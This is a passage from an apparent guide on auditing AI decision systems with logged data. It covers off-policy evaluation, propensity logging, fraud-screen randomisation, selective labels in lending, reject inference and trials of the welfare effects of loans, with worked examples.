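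If a deployer uses the same log to choose the best policy and to estimate how well it performs, the estimate will be too optimistic, because the chosen policy scored highest partly by luck. In Li's tests, fitting the outcome model on separate data made the estimates even more optimistic. Scoring each policy on cases not used to choose it cut the bias by 58% to 92%. Strictly, this measures how well the method of choosing policies works, since each split of the data produces a slightly different policy.

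In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) had to estimate the propensities of tutoring systems from student records, and they used agreement between the estimators as a sign of reliability. Disagreement is certainly a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because all the estimators can miss the same unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome.

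### Payments that get through at random

Suppose a payment screen marks 10,000 payments for blocking but lets each one through with probability 5%. Of the 500 that get through, 200 prove legitimate and 300 fraudulent. Each of the legitimate ones stands for 20 in the original 10,000, so the screen's rule wrongly blocks about 200/0.05 = 4,000 payments. (It really blocked about 3,800 of them, because 200 got through.)

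The uncertainty comes from the random draw. If 4,000 of the payments are legitimate, the number that get through has a standard deviation of √(4,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 13.8. Multiplying by 20 gives a standard deviation of 276 for the estimate, and 1.96 times that is about 540, so the 95% interval is roughly 3,460 to 4,540. The self-normalised estimate is also 4,000, since 40% of the payments that got through were legitimate. Its interval is narrower, about 3,580 to 4,420, because it uses the known total of 10,000.

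The company has to let 300 fraudulent payments through to learn this. At a rate of 1%, it would expect only 60, but the first interval would widen to about 2,770–5,230. Lenders can do something similar by approving a few applicants at random, although a bad loan costs more and takes longer to detect.

Stripe, an online payment processor, has used this method. Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* described how the company scored payments from 0 to 100 for fraud and blocked those above a threshold. A later model, trained on the same amount of data, seemed much worse. Because the earlier model had been blocking fraud, the new one could not learn from those cases, and nobody could tell how it would have handled them.

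The simplest remedy was to let 5% of the high-scoring payments through. In Manapat's invented example, the system marks 100,000 of a million payments for blocking but lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. That rate implies 80,000 frauds among all the marked payments. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, so the rule catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. The same data can show how well a threshold of 62 or an entirely new model would perform.

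Letting through a uniform 5% of marked payments spends much of the budget on ones that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommended letting through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. This saves money but creates very large weights. When a payment with a propensity of 1 in 10,000 got through, it counted as 10,000 payments, and Stripe's 90-day figures jumped as such payments entered and left the window. One legitimate payment of this kind would raise the estimate in the first example from 4,000 to 14,000, more than the number of payments the screen marked.

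Manapat also warned against randomising each payment separately. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten more times, and these attempts are not independent, so a single random choice should apply to the whole checkout session.

Stripe's *How we built it* reports that the company's fraud system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and that around 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent. Among a million payments, that would be about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 wrongly blocked payments. So even if the system caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. A complete assessment needs both the share of legitimate payments the system blocks and the share of its blocks that are mistakes.

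### What to record at the moment of decision

Most of what off-policy evaluation needs is cheap to store at the time and hard to recover afterwards.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as they stood at the decision | Analysts have to run other policies on the same information |
| Candidate actions | A new policy can choose only what was available |
| The system's choice and its propensity | The propensity is the denominator of the weight |
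| Model version and settings | Propensities change with every update |
| Final human action | Staff may override the system |
| Outcome and its date | Every case needs the same time to reach an outcome |

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a system built at Microsoft that automatically stores the probability of each choice and attaches outcomes later. The system chose articles for the MSN homepage, where editors sometimes replaced its choice with a breaking story. Many logging systems would record the editor's article beside the probability of the system's article. When the researchers simulated this error in 10% of their training records, the estimated performance of the resulting policy was off by a factor of three, whereas with correct records it was within 5%.

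Overrides distort the estimate more when staff have good reasons for them. Suppose a system refuses an application with probability 0.9 and approves it with probability 0.1, and a reviewer changes some refusals to approvals after noticing something reassuring. If the log records these as "approved, 0.1", each gets a weight of 10, and the estimate makes approving people at random look much safer than it is.

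The deployer should store the recommendation and the final action separately, and use the recommendation's propensity for the weights. This estimates what would happen if the system made different recommendations and staff responded to them as they do now. Weighting the final actions instead would require the probability that staff would choose each action, which nobody knows.

Outcomes also need a fixed waiting period, which was ten minutes on MSN. Disputes over card payments can take two months, so Manapat waited 60 days before using the data. Without such a rule, actions whose good results arrive quickly look better than they are. Agarwal and colleagues found that recording the clicks on two popular articles early inflated a policy's estimated performance by a factor of 1.3.

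### Checking the weights

An auditor can inspect the weights before looking at any outcomes. The largest weight shows how far one case can move the result. In the refund table, the largest weight is 5, so each hard request that the AI handled accounts for 36% of the total weight.

The effective sample size summarises how unevenly the weights fall:

effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For the eight requests, the effective sample size is 13.75²/54.7 ≈ 3.5, so the log is roughly as informative as three or four cases recorded under the new policy. When a system takes many actions in a row, the weights multiply and the effective sample size can fall close to one.

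The weights should also average about one. For any case, the expected weight is the sum over actions of propensity × (new probability/propensity), which reduces to the sum of the new policy's probabilities, or one. With only eight cases, the table's average of 1.7 could be due to chance. In a log of 100,000 cases with moderate weights, the same average would point to wrong propensities or missing records.

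These checks have limits. Li tried flagging settings where the effective sample size fell below 36% of the log or a measure of missing overlap was too high. In simulated data not used to set this rule, the plain weighting estimate was off by more than 10% in 52% of the flagged settings and 7% of the others. But the cut-off did not transfer to larger logs. And among policies evaluated on the same log, those with a lower effective sample size had a larger error only slightly more often than expected by chance.

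The effective sample size can mislead if the propensities are wrong. When Li assigned every case the average propensity, the settings with the highest effective sample sizes had the largest errors, about 35% compared with 4% for those with the lowest. Equal propensities give equal weights, and therefore a high effective sample size, even when the propensities are wrong. An auditor should therefore ask where the propensities came from before checking how the weights are spread.

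### Rules that leave nothing to chance

If the payment screen blocked every payment that scored above 50, there would be no overlap for those payments. A lower threshold, such as 40, would still be easy to evaluate, because the company knows what happened to payments that scored between 40 and 50. A higher threshold would be hard to evaluate because it would release payments whose outcomes nobody has seen, and a longer log of the same kind would not include those outcomes.

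Software may still return a number. Suppose the refund company lets the AI handle only easy requests and wants to estimate the AI's failure rate on all requests. In the earlier example, the true answer was 12.5%, the average of 5% for easy requests and 20% for hard ones. Inverse propensity weighting would return 2.5%, because it counts zero failures for the hard half. The self-normalised form would return 5%, as if hard requests failed at the same rate as easy ones. The average weight of 0.5 shows that the log covers only half of what the new policy would do.

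Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that the gap equals the contribution of the missing actions, here 50% × 20% = 10 percentage points. This error makes a new policy look worse than it is when the outcome is a reward, as in their work, but safer than it is when the outcome is a harm.

Tanaka and colleagues avoid the problem for ranked lists. Even if a website always shows the same list to the same kind of user, the user's clicks are partly random. They weight each item by its click probability under the new ranking divided by its click probability under the old one. In their example, one item's click probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.48, so its weight is 2.4. This works if every item has some chance of a click and if what follows a click depends only on that item. A refused loan applicant sees only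 the refusal, so loan decisions offer no similar randomness.

*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) instead uses records from other domains. In a case like the refund company's, this would mean assuming that the AI performs about as well on the company's hard requests as on another firm's.

### Deciding where to randomise

The deployer can choose the propensities to make later estimates more precise. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows that choosing uniformly at random protects best against the worst case when the deployer knows nothing about the outcomes or about which policy it will evaluate. However, this usually wastes data. In one simulation with 10,000 items to recommend, the new policy chose among the ten best. A logging policy that concentrated on ten promising items gave as accurate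 an estimate from 1,000 records as uniform randomisation did from 100,000.

When the outcome is yes or no, and the deployer knows both the new policy and how often each action leads to a "yes", the best propensity for inverse propensity weighting is proportional to:

π(a|x) × √μ(a, x)

Here μ is the probability of a "yes". Suppose one recommendation gets a "yes" 90% of the time and another 10%, and the new policy would choose the better one only 10% of the time. Multiplying the new policy's probability of choosing each recommendation by √μ gives 0.1 × √0.9 ≈ 0.095 for the better one and 0.9 × √0.1 ≈ 0.285 for the other, so the deployer should show the better one a quarter of the time. This gives a more precise estimate than running the new policy itself, and users get better results in the meantime.

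The second advantage disappears when "yes" means that someone came to harm. The formula then favours the more harmful actions, because they produce more of the events the analyst is counting. Stripe does the opposite, letting through the fewest of the payments it judges most dangerous and accepting the large weights that result. A deployer measuring harm will usually have to compromise by limiting how often it takes a risky action and setting a minimum propensity that keeps the largest weight manageable.

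Douglas and colleagues show that excluding unpromising actions from the randomization can reduce total error when the log is small. This is a poor trade-off for an audit, because the resulting bias does not shrink as the log grows and auditors cannot determine its size from the data.

### Several model versions, or no propensities

Logs often span several versions of a system. Suppose version A approved a certain kind of application with probability 0.01 and version B with probability 0.5, and each version decided half the cases. If the new policy would always approve such applications, an approval by version A gets a weight of 100, even though the combined log contains many similar approvals from version B. "Balanced" weighting divides by the average probability across versions, 0.255, so every approval gets a weight of about 3.9.

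Balanced weighting is sometimes more precise than an alternative that gives more weight to the steadier versions, and sometimes less. In *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, Huh and Seo (2026) derive a combination that has the smallest variance, in large samples, within a broad class that includes both. It generally did better in their experiments. Both their method and balanced weighting require knowing what every version would have done with every case, so the deployer has to keep old versions or their probabilities. These methods also assume that each version faced the same mix of cases. If version A ran last year and version B this year, pooling their data brings back the problems of a before-and-after comparison.

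Some systems have no usable propensities. At Meta, an advertisement passes through several ranking models, auctions and business rules before anyone sees it, and no single probability describes the result. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to predict whether a record came from the existing system or from a candidate replacement. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.6 to the candidate and 0.2 to the existing system, the record's weight is 0.6/0.2 = 3. They use these weights to fit an outcome model that is more accurate for the advertisements the candidates would show.

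Malmir and colleagues tested the method on live traffic in which each of five candidates had served users. With a doubly robust correction, it picked the candidate with the highest click rate in 44% of random subsamples, compared with 20% for a random guess. The two leading candidates were almost tied, and the researchers conclude that only a live test could show which was better.

They also give a rule for when to trust the log, based on the share of each candidate policy's choices for which the log has little or no similar data. If outcomes are between 0 and 1 and the log has enough data everywhere else, choosing the apparent best candidate can lose at most about twice the largest such share. If that exceeds the loss the company can accept, it should run a live test. This standard is demanding for rare harms, because an uncovered share of 1% allows a loss of about two percentage points,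 as large as the whole rate of treatment failure in the AI Consult trial.

The classifier replaces missing probabilities, but it can't supply missing outcomes or reveal unrecorded reasons for a decision.

### Estimating results without any AI

An analyst can use a log to estimate what would happen with no AI only if the deployer sometimes took that option. What counts as taking it depends on the baseline. The city office's old points rule is a formula, so an analyst can run it on stored applications and weight the cases in which the recorded decision matches the rule's. This works if the system sometimes made the decisions the old rule would have made, and if the outcome depends only on the decision.

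The company cannot rerun staff judgement in this way, so to estimate how staff would do alone, it needs cases they decided without seeing the AI's output. The refund table contains three. Weighting them by their own propensities gives staff a self-normalised rating of 3.8, against 3.3 for the AI, but eight requests are far too few to show which is better. If the company had randomised only among the AI's possible recommendations, it could compare one AI policy with another but not with staff who receive no recommendation.

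The payment screen is an easier case because removing it means allowing every payment, and the log contains allowed payments at every score. But fraudsters choose their targets, and a company that blocks 95% of suspicious payments attracts fewer of them than one that blocks none. The log covers only payments attempted while the screen is on, so it probably understates the fraud that would follow if the company switched the screen off.

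A deployer that expects to compare the AI with staff deciding alone can include "no AI" among the actions it assigns at random and record its propensity. The ordinary log then contains a randomised holdout. If only 2% of cases go to staff alone, each has a weight of 50 in the estimate for staff, which makes that estimate noisy, so the deployer should assign a larger share to staff if it wants to detect smaller harms.

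## Credit decisions and the missing outcomes of refused applicants

A lender's records contain selective labels, because the lender learns whether someone repays only by making the loan. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied in *The Selective Labels Problem* how this complicates any comparison between a predictive model and the people who made the past decisions. Those people may have known things about the applicants that nobody recorded, so approved and refused applicants can differ in ways an analyst can't see. D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision process the evaluator hopes to improve.

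Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 6,000 of them, and 5% of those (300 people) default. The table shows what the default rate would have been if the lender had approved everyone, under different assumptions about how many of the 4,000 refused applicants would have defaulted.

| Default rate among the refused | Defaults among all 10,000 | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|
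| 0% | 300 | 3% |
| 5%, as among the approved | 500 | 5% |
| 15% | 900 | 9% |
| 100% | 4,300 | 43% |

If the lender's screening works at all, the refused applicants are probably riskier than the approved ones, so the answer is likely to be above 5%. The records are consistent with any figure from there up to 43%, and a longer log from the same lender would not narrow the range. The answer also depends on the terms of the loan, since someone who could repay $200 might default on $5,000. The estimand should therefore state the amount, the interest rate and the repayment period.

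Lending to a few refused applicants at random narrows the range quickly. If the lender approves 200 of the 4,000 by lottery and 30 of them default, the estimated default rate is 15% among the refused and 9% overall. (This is inverse propensity weighting, with each of the 200 counting for 20 refused applicants.) The 95% interval for the refused runs from about 10% to 20%, so the overall rate is probably between 7% and 11%, a range of about four percentage points instead of 40.

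### Testing a model on approved loans

Lenders usually test a new model on loans they have already made. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) could check how well this works because Kreditech, a German provider of small consumer loans, had granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. Of these borrowers, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of the applicants whom the company had accepted in the normal way.

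The researchers trained a model on accepted applicants and tested it on both that group and the unscored sample. Of the 30% of accepted applicants that the model rated safest, 84% had repaid. The figure in the unscored sample was 79%, so the usual test on accepted applicants made the model's approvals look safer than they were. But the same test made the model look worse at ranking people, with an AUC of 0.73 among accepted applicants and 0.80 in the unscored sample. This is probably because accepted applicants have all passed the same screening and resemble each other, which makes them harder to rank than a mixed group.

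The usual test also did not help in choosing between models. When Kozodoi and colleagues ranked versions of one model by AUC on accepted applicants, the ranking had almost no correlation (0.01) with the ranking in the unscored sample. The versions differed only in their settings, so some of the mismatch may be noise among models that were about equally good.

The unscored sample, with its 66% default rate, can't represent the same population as Kreditech's log. The log contains 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 rejected ones, and even if every rejected applicant would have defaulted, the overall default rate would be only 58%. Perhaps the log omits some rejected applications, or the company made the unscored loans at another time or to a riskier group. The sample still shows how models perform on people whom nobody screened, but the factor of 1.7 may reflect more than the effect of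 screening.

In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) used 7,414 personal loan applications from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The default rate for all applicants could therefore be anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, to 56%, if all of them would have. Testing on funded applicants alone overstated the AUC of some models, including those trained only on funded loans. For every method the researchers tried, it also understated the gap in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and everyone else.

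These results come partly from a simulation. Coston and colleagues fitted models of funding and default to a fifth of the applicants, which would include only about 13 real defaults, then used those models to generate artificial decisions and outcomes. Because the artificial defaults followed the pattern among funded loans, refused applicants could not turn out riskier than funded ones with the same recorded traits. The study shows that testing on funded loans can mislead even when the records contain everything relevant, but it can't show how much worse the error becomes when relevant information is missing.

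### A fairness gap that approved loans can't show

Suppose that half of the 10,000 applicants live in towns and half in the countryside, and that 15% of refused applicants in each group would default.

| | Town | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Approved | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| Approved and repaid | 3,325 | 2,375 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 1,275 | 2,125 |
| Share of good payers approved | 72% | 53% |

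A creditworthy person in the countryside has a much lower chance of getting a loan. But an analyst who looks only at approved loans will see no gap, because the lender approved every good payer in that data, in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equality of opportunity, which compares approval rates among good payers, always shows a gap of zero among accepted applicants. For two other common fairness measures, the gap among accepted applicants can be zero when the true gap is not.

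The lender fully observes its approval rates, 70% and 50%, so it knows that it refuses a larger share of applicants in the countryside. But it can't tell from its own records whether the people it refuses there are worse risks, and in the example they are not.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders often guess whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The crudest method counts all of them as defaulters. Other methods fit a model to the approved loans and use it to predict outcomes for refused applicants, or give extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble them.

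Methods that rely on this kind of model need two assumptions, which Coston and colleagues state. First, among applicants with the same recorded traits, those refused must be as likely to default, if given credit, as those approved. Second, every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval, which is the overlap condition again.

Lenders rarely have both complete records of their reasons and variation in how they treat similar applicants. When loan officers use their judgement, similar applicants often get different decisions, but the officers' reasons may be unrecorded and may bear on repayment. When a fixed score decides, there are no hidden reasons, but nobody below the cut-off gets a loan, so the model has to extrapolate to people unlike any whose repayment is in its data. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*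 that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even if the records are complete, and the need to extrapolate is one reason to agree.

In the running example, suppose a model fitted to approved loans predicts that 10% of refused applicants would default, when the truth is 15%. The lender would estimate an overall default rate of 7% instead of 9%. The error also distorts the comparison between groups, even though it is the same size in both. Valdrighi and colleagues show that, for the gap in repayment rates:

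estimated gap = true gap + r₁e₁ − r₀e₀

Here r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and e is the average error in the predicted repayment rate for those applicants. In truth, 92% of town applicants and 90% of countryside applicants would repay, a gap of two points. The model overestimates repayment among refused applicants by five points in both groups, but the lender refuses 30% of town applicants and 50% of countryside applicants. The estimated gap is therefore 2 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 1 point, half its true size. An auditor can therefore misjudge fairness even when the model's average error among refused applicants is the same in both groups, if the lender refuses one group more often.

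Kozodoi and colleagues used Kreditech's unscored loans to test reject inference against real outcomes. One such method, "parcelling", divides refused applicants into bands by predicted risk and labels a random share of each band as defaulters. The researchers' own method, "shallow self-learning", uses a simple model to label only the refused applicants whose outcomes it predicts most confidently. A more complex model then learns from the enlarged data.

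| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC, accepted applicants | AUC, unscored sample | Repaid among the safest 30%, unscored sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.730 | 0.801 | 79.4% |
| Count all as defaulters | 0.733 | 0.680 | 72.5% |
| Parcelling | 0.728 | 0.804 | 78.5% |
| Shallow self-learning | 0.736 | 0.807 | 80.0% |

Counting all refused applicants as defaulters appeared to improve the model slightly when tested on accepted loans, but made it much worse on the unscored sample. The model had partly learned to reproduce the lender's past refusals. Among the safest 30%, the best method beat using no reject inference by 0.6 percentage points. That is about four borrowers out of 590, so another sample could easily have reversed the ranking. Reject inference seems to offer a small gain at best, and a lender without a random sample can't tell whether it helped.

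Kozodoi and colleagues suggest a partial check for lenders in that position. They add some refused applicants to a test set of accepted ones and see which accepted borrowers the revised model would displace. Their "kickout" score is essentially the share of known defaulters displaced minus the share of known good payers displaced. If the old model had selected 20 defaulters and 80 good payers, and the new one drops five of the defaulters and eight of the good payers, the score is 25% − 10% = 0.15. Across 28 versions of self-learning, the ranking on this score had a correlation of 0.41 with the ranking in the unscored sample. That is much better than the correlation from testing on accepted loans, but still weak. The score also relies on the assumption that refused applicants are riskier on average than accepted ones.

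In medicine, researchers tend to make the opposite assumption, that a missing outcome is a good one. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe models trained on hospital data in which patients who were never tested are labeled healthy. If 10% of men and 10% of women have a disease, but doctors test 80% of the sick men and 40% of the sick women, the data will show rates of 8% and 4%. A model trained on these data may recommend fewer tests for women, which would keep their cases out of the next dataset too.

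De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using agreement between experts to infer missing outcomes. If nearly all the experts would refuse a certain kind of case, the analyst assumes it would have turned out badly. This is reasonable when the experts have learned from experience, but a lender's staff may never have seen such an applicant repay because none of them ever approved one. They would also agree if they shared a prejudice.

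### What an exploration sample costs

An exploration sample, like the 200 random loans in the first example, replaces these assumptions with a lottery.

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a large experiment with a Nigerian company that lends through a smartphone app. From August 2019 to February 2020, the company approved a random 4% of new applicants whatever their credit score, unless the application looked fraudulent. It also randomly set the limit on each person's first loan, between $3 and $36. These low limits kept possible losses small, but repayment of a $3 loan is a weak guide to repayment of a large one, and the company's loans go up to $528.

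Suppose the lender in the earlier example earns $80 on each repaid loan and loses $600 on each default. The 200 random loans bring in 170 × $80 = $13,600 and lose 30 × $600 = $18,000, so the sample costs $4,400. Lending breaks even at a default rate of 80/680, or about 12%. If the lender uses the sample to identify a group of 1,000 refused applicants who default only 6% of the time, lending to them would earn about $39,000.

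But a group that makes up a quarter of the refused would have only about 50 people in the sample. If three of them defaulted, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 17%, so the lender could not be sure of breaking even. A lender can concentrate its random approvals near the cut-off, as Stripe does with payments. It then learns little about applicants further below it, so an auditor should not accept the result as an estimate for all refused applicants.

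Defaults harm borrowers as well as the lender. The 30 borrowers who default may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record, which they would have avoided if the lender had refused them. At Kreditech, about 1,300 of the 1,967 people who got unscored loans defaulted. The Nigerian lender charged no late fees, but it barred defaulters from borrowing again. A lender could agree not to pursue people in the exploration sample or report them to credit bureaus, but borrowers who learned of this might repay less often, and the sample would then overstate the risk.

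Doing without an exploration sample also does harm, and it falls on refused applicants. If 15% of the 4,000 would default, the lender is turning away 3,400 people who would repay, and it will go on doing so because it never sees how they would have repaid. I think exploration is easiest to defend where the loans are small and the lender first excludes anyone who plainly can't afford them. The results then apply only to applicants who were eligible for the lottery.

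### Lenient and strict loan officers

When several people decide on applications, some approve applicants whom others would have refused. If the lender assigns applications to officers at random, these differences can substitute for an experiment. Lakkaraju and colleagues use them in a method called contraction, which starts from the most lenient decision-maker.

Suppose two officers each receive 10,000 applicants at random. The lenient officer approves 8,000, of whom 720 default. The strict one approves 6,000, of whom 360 default. An analyst then uses a model to remove the 2,000 riskiest borrowers, as rated by the model, from the lenient officer's 8,000. If 300 of the remaining 6,000 defaulted, the model's selection has 60 fewer defaults than the strict officer's, with the same number of approvals. This comparison uses only observed outcomes, and it allows for the officers having used any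 amount of unrecorded information.

The method can evaluate only policies stricter than the most lenient officer. It also tests the model in combination with that officer, who has already refused 2,000 applicants. If the model alone would have approved some of them, its real performance could be better or worse than the test result.

The officers' records also put bounds on the default rate for the whole population. Among the lenient officer's applicants, 7.2% got a loan and defaulted and 20% have no outcome, so the overall rate must be between 7.2% and 27.2%. The strict officer's records give a range of 3.6% to 43.6%, which doesn't narrow the first. But suppose a third officer approves 7,000 of another 10,000 applicants and chooses badly, so that 900 default. That officer's range is 9% to 39%. Since the three groups differ only by chance, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it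 is between 9% and 27.2%.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that ranges of this kind are as narrow as the data allow without further assumptions. They also give the condition for an exact answer. With only the first two officers, the formula is the difference in defaults divided by the difference in approvals:

(7.2% − 3.6%) / (80% − 60%) = 18%

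If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, 18% is the default rate among the extra 2,000 borrowers. To treat it as the rate for all applicants, an analyst must assume that leniency changes approval chances equally for risky and safe applicants with the same recorded traits. This assumption is doubtful, because both officers will approve the obviously safe applicants and refuse the obviously risky ones. Chen and colleagues themselves call it very strong and often implausible.

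They tested both approaches on 10,459 home-loan applications with known outcomes, by simulating ten loan officers and hiding the outcomes of the applicants those officers refused. Classifiers trained with the ranges were more accurate than those trained with the exact formula, even when the simulation satisfied the formula's condition. The formula divides one estimated quantity by another, which makes it unstable. The test can't show how often real officers behave like the simulated ones, and a lender had already approved every applicant in the data.

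An auditor first needs to check how the lender assigns applications to officers. If experienced staff get the difficult cases, their borrowers will default more often for reasons unrelated to leniency. The method also stops working when a single model decides every case, because there are no stricter and more lenient officers to compare.

### When one model is better whatever the missing outcomes

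Two models can sometimes be compared even when the range for each is wide, because only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison, as with the judge and the bail tool.

Suppose the current model and an alternative disagree about 260 applicants in one group. The lender knows the outcomes of 200 of them, and the alternative is right about 150 of those and wrong about 50. Even if the current model is right about all of the other 60, the alternative makes 150 − 50 − 60 = 40 fewer errors.

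Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this reasoning to accuracy and fairness together. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups, and fairness by the gap in approval rates. An auditor fills in every missing outcome so that the current model is right, then checks whether any other model would be at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. They prove that if such a model exists, there is a single alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the approval gap, whatever the missing outcomes really are. They also show how to construct the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement.

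This is a strong result because it requires no guess about refused applicants, and it bears directly on whether a lender could have used a less discriminatory model. But it needs some recorded repayments and some recorded defaults among every kind of applicant, so it doesn't apply to a lender that has always enforced a fixed cut-off. The worst-case reasoning also favours caution, because anyone an alternative model would newly approve is likely to have a missing outcome, which counts against that model, while the borrowers it would newly refuse have known outcomes. An auditor could therefore more easily prove that a lender should refuse certain people than that it should approve others.

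If the auditor assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded traits are equally risky, the methods of Liu, Molinari and Velez give exact estimates with confidence intervals. So far their work is theoretical, and they have not applied it to credit data.

### Did refusal hurt the applicant?

All of these methods estimate repayment, which is the lender's outcome. One borrower might repay by going without food, and another might default but keep a job because the loan paid for a car repair. Repayment records therefore can't show whether a loan helped or harmed even the people who were approved. To find out whether refusal harms applicants, a researcher has to compare the later lives of people who got a loan with those of similar people who didn't.

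Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, made the comparison at a South African lender that charged about 200% a year on four-month loans. The typical loan in the study was $127, or 40% of the borrower's gross monthly income. Between September and November 2004, loan officers at eight branches sorted the new applicants they would normally reject into 705 clearly unsuitable ones and 787 marginal ones. A computer randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for approval. The officers could still refuse them, and lent to 53% of the 325, compared with 2% of the other 462.

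Surveyors who knew nothing about the experiment interviewed 626 of the households six to twelve months later. Applicants given this second look were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job. Their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month and 7.4 points more likely to be above the poverty line, although the last result could be due to chance. Borrowers seem to have used the money partly to get to work and cope with emergencies. People given a second look reported 28% more loans in total, so refused applicants did not simply borrow the same amount elsewhere.

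These figures include everyone who received a second look, even those who got no loan. Karlan and Zinman suggest roughly doubling them to estimate the effect on actual borrowers. Doubling would put the employment gain at about 22 percentage points, but about 85% of the people surveyed had jobs, which leaves hardly any room for a gain that large. The effect's direction is credible, but its true size is probably smaller.

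Not every outcome improved. A mental health index combining depression and stress was 0.15 standard deviations worse, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. J-PAL, a research network that summarised the trial, reports that men had fewer symptoms of depression despite feeling more stress. Credit records up to 27 months later showed no sign that the loans had trapped people in debt. Access to a loan made applicants about seven percentage points more likely to have a credit score but did not change the average score.

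The trial also shows that credit records are a poor measure of a borrower's welfare. About a year after the experiment, people with higher credit scores did slightly worse on the survey's overall index of well-being (a correlation of −0.10). A lender would therefore have learned almost nothing from later credit scores about whether its refusals had harmed applicants.

The lender also profited from the marginal loans, earning an estimated $32 on each. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of them in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary first loans. But these loans were not an exploration sample of all refused applicants, because the lottery excluded the clearly unsuitable ones and the officers then chose whom to lend to among those the computer had selected. Both steps probably made the repayment rate higher than it would have been for refused applicants in general.

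The Nigerian trial had no such second filter. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 1,618 applicants by phone about three months after they applied. Among applicants whose scores would normally have led to refusal, automatic approval raised borrowing from the company by $30 on average and subjective well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly because of fewer symptoms of depression. It had no significant effect on income, spending or the ability to cope with emergencies, and the researchers ruled out large effects in either direction. Offering bigger loans made no detectable difference to well-being.

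An effect of 0.281 is surprisingly large for $30 of credit at 15% to 22% a month. Björkegren and colleagues cite an average of 0.105 for cash transfers, which were far larger and didn't have to be repaid. Two features of the survey may have inflated the result. Applicants had to reply to a text message to take part, and only about 3% of the 46,937 people in the experiment were in the analysis. Borrowers in difficulty may have been less willing to reply. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in response between groups and weeks, but weighting can't correct for differences in how borrowers were faring. Borrowers also had yet to repay 46% of the money they had received, so the survey measured much of the relief of getting a loan before the burden of repaying it.

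Together, the trials cast doubt on the assumption that refusing a risky applicant protects her, at least when the loan is small and she has few alternatives. They don't show that a larger loan, or a third one in a row, would help. They also measure the effect of approving a loan, while an auditor wants to know the effect of using the AI. If a model refuses 500 people whom loan officers would have approved, the harm depends on how a loan would have affected them. The South African estimate is a reasonable starting point only for people near the cut-off in a similar market.

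### A lender's claim of wider access

Some lenders say their models help applicants by approving more of them. *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2019, reports results supplied by the online lender Upstart. Upstart's model, which used machine learning and information beyond the usual credit file, approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower.

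The baseline was a hypothetical model that used standard credit data without machine learning. If that model was a good one, the comparison isolates the effect of Upstart's technology. But a model can approve more people simply because its cut-off is looser, so the comparison also has to hold the default rate constant. Selective labels make this difficult, as an example with invented figures shows.

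| | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 4,500 | 180 |
| Only the new model approves | 1,850 | 148 |
| Only the traditional model approves | 500 | Unknown |

The new model approves 6,350 people, 27% more than the traditional model's 5,000. If the lender uses the new model, it knows that 5.2% of its borrowers default. The default rate under the traditional model could be anywhere from 3.6% to 13.6%, because nobody lent to the 500 applicants whom only that model would have approved. The lender can't tell from these records whether the new model found more good borrowers or just accepted more risk. Lending to a small exploration sample of those 500 applicants would settle the question.

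The net increase also does not show that 500 people lose access. They may be no worse off if another lender approves them, and some of the 1,850 might have found a loan elsewhere anyway. Comparing average interest rates has a similar weakness, since the two averages may cover different borrowers. Comparing the rates that both models offer to the same 4,500 people would be more informative.

A claim about access therefore covers only one lender's decisions, and a deployer needs more evidence to show that applicants benefited. It could randomly assign each application to one of two models, then use credit bureau records to track how much every applicant, including those it refused, borrowed from all lenders. Surveying both groups a year later about work, hardship and stress would show whether the extra loans had helped them.

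## When nothing was randomised

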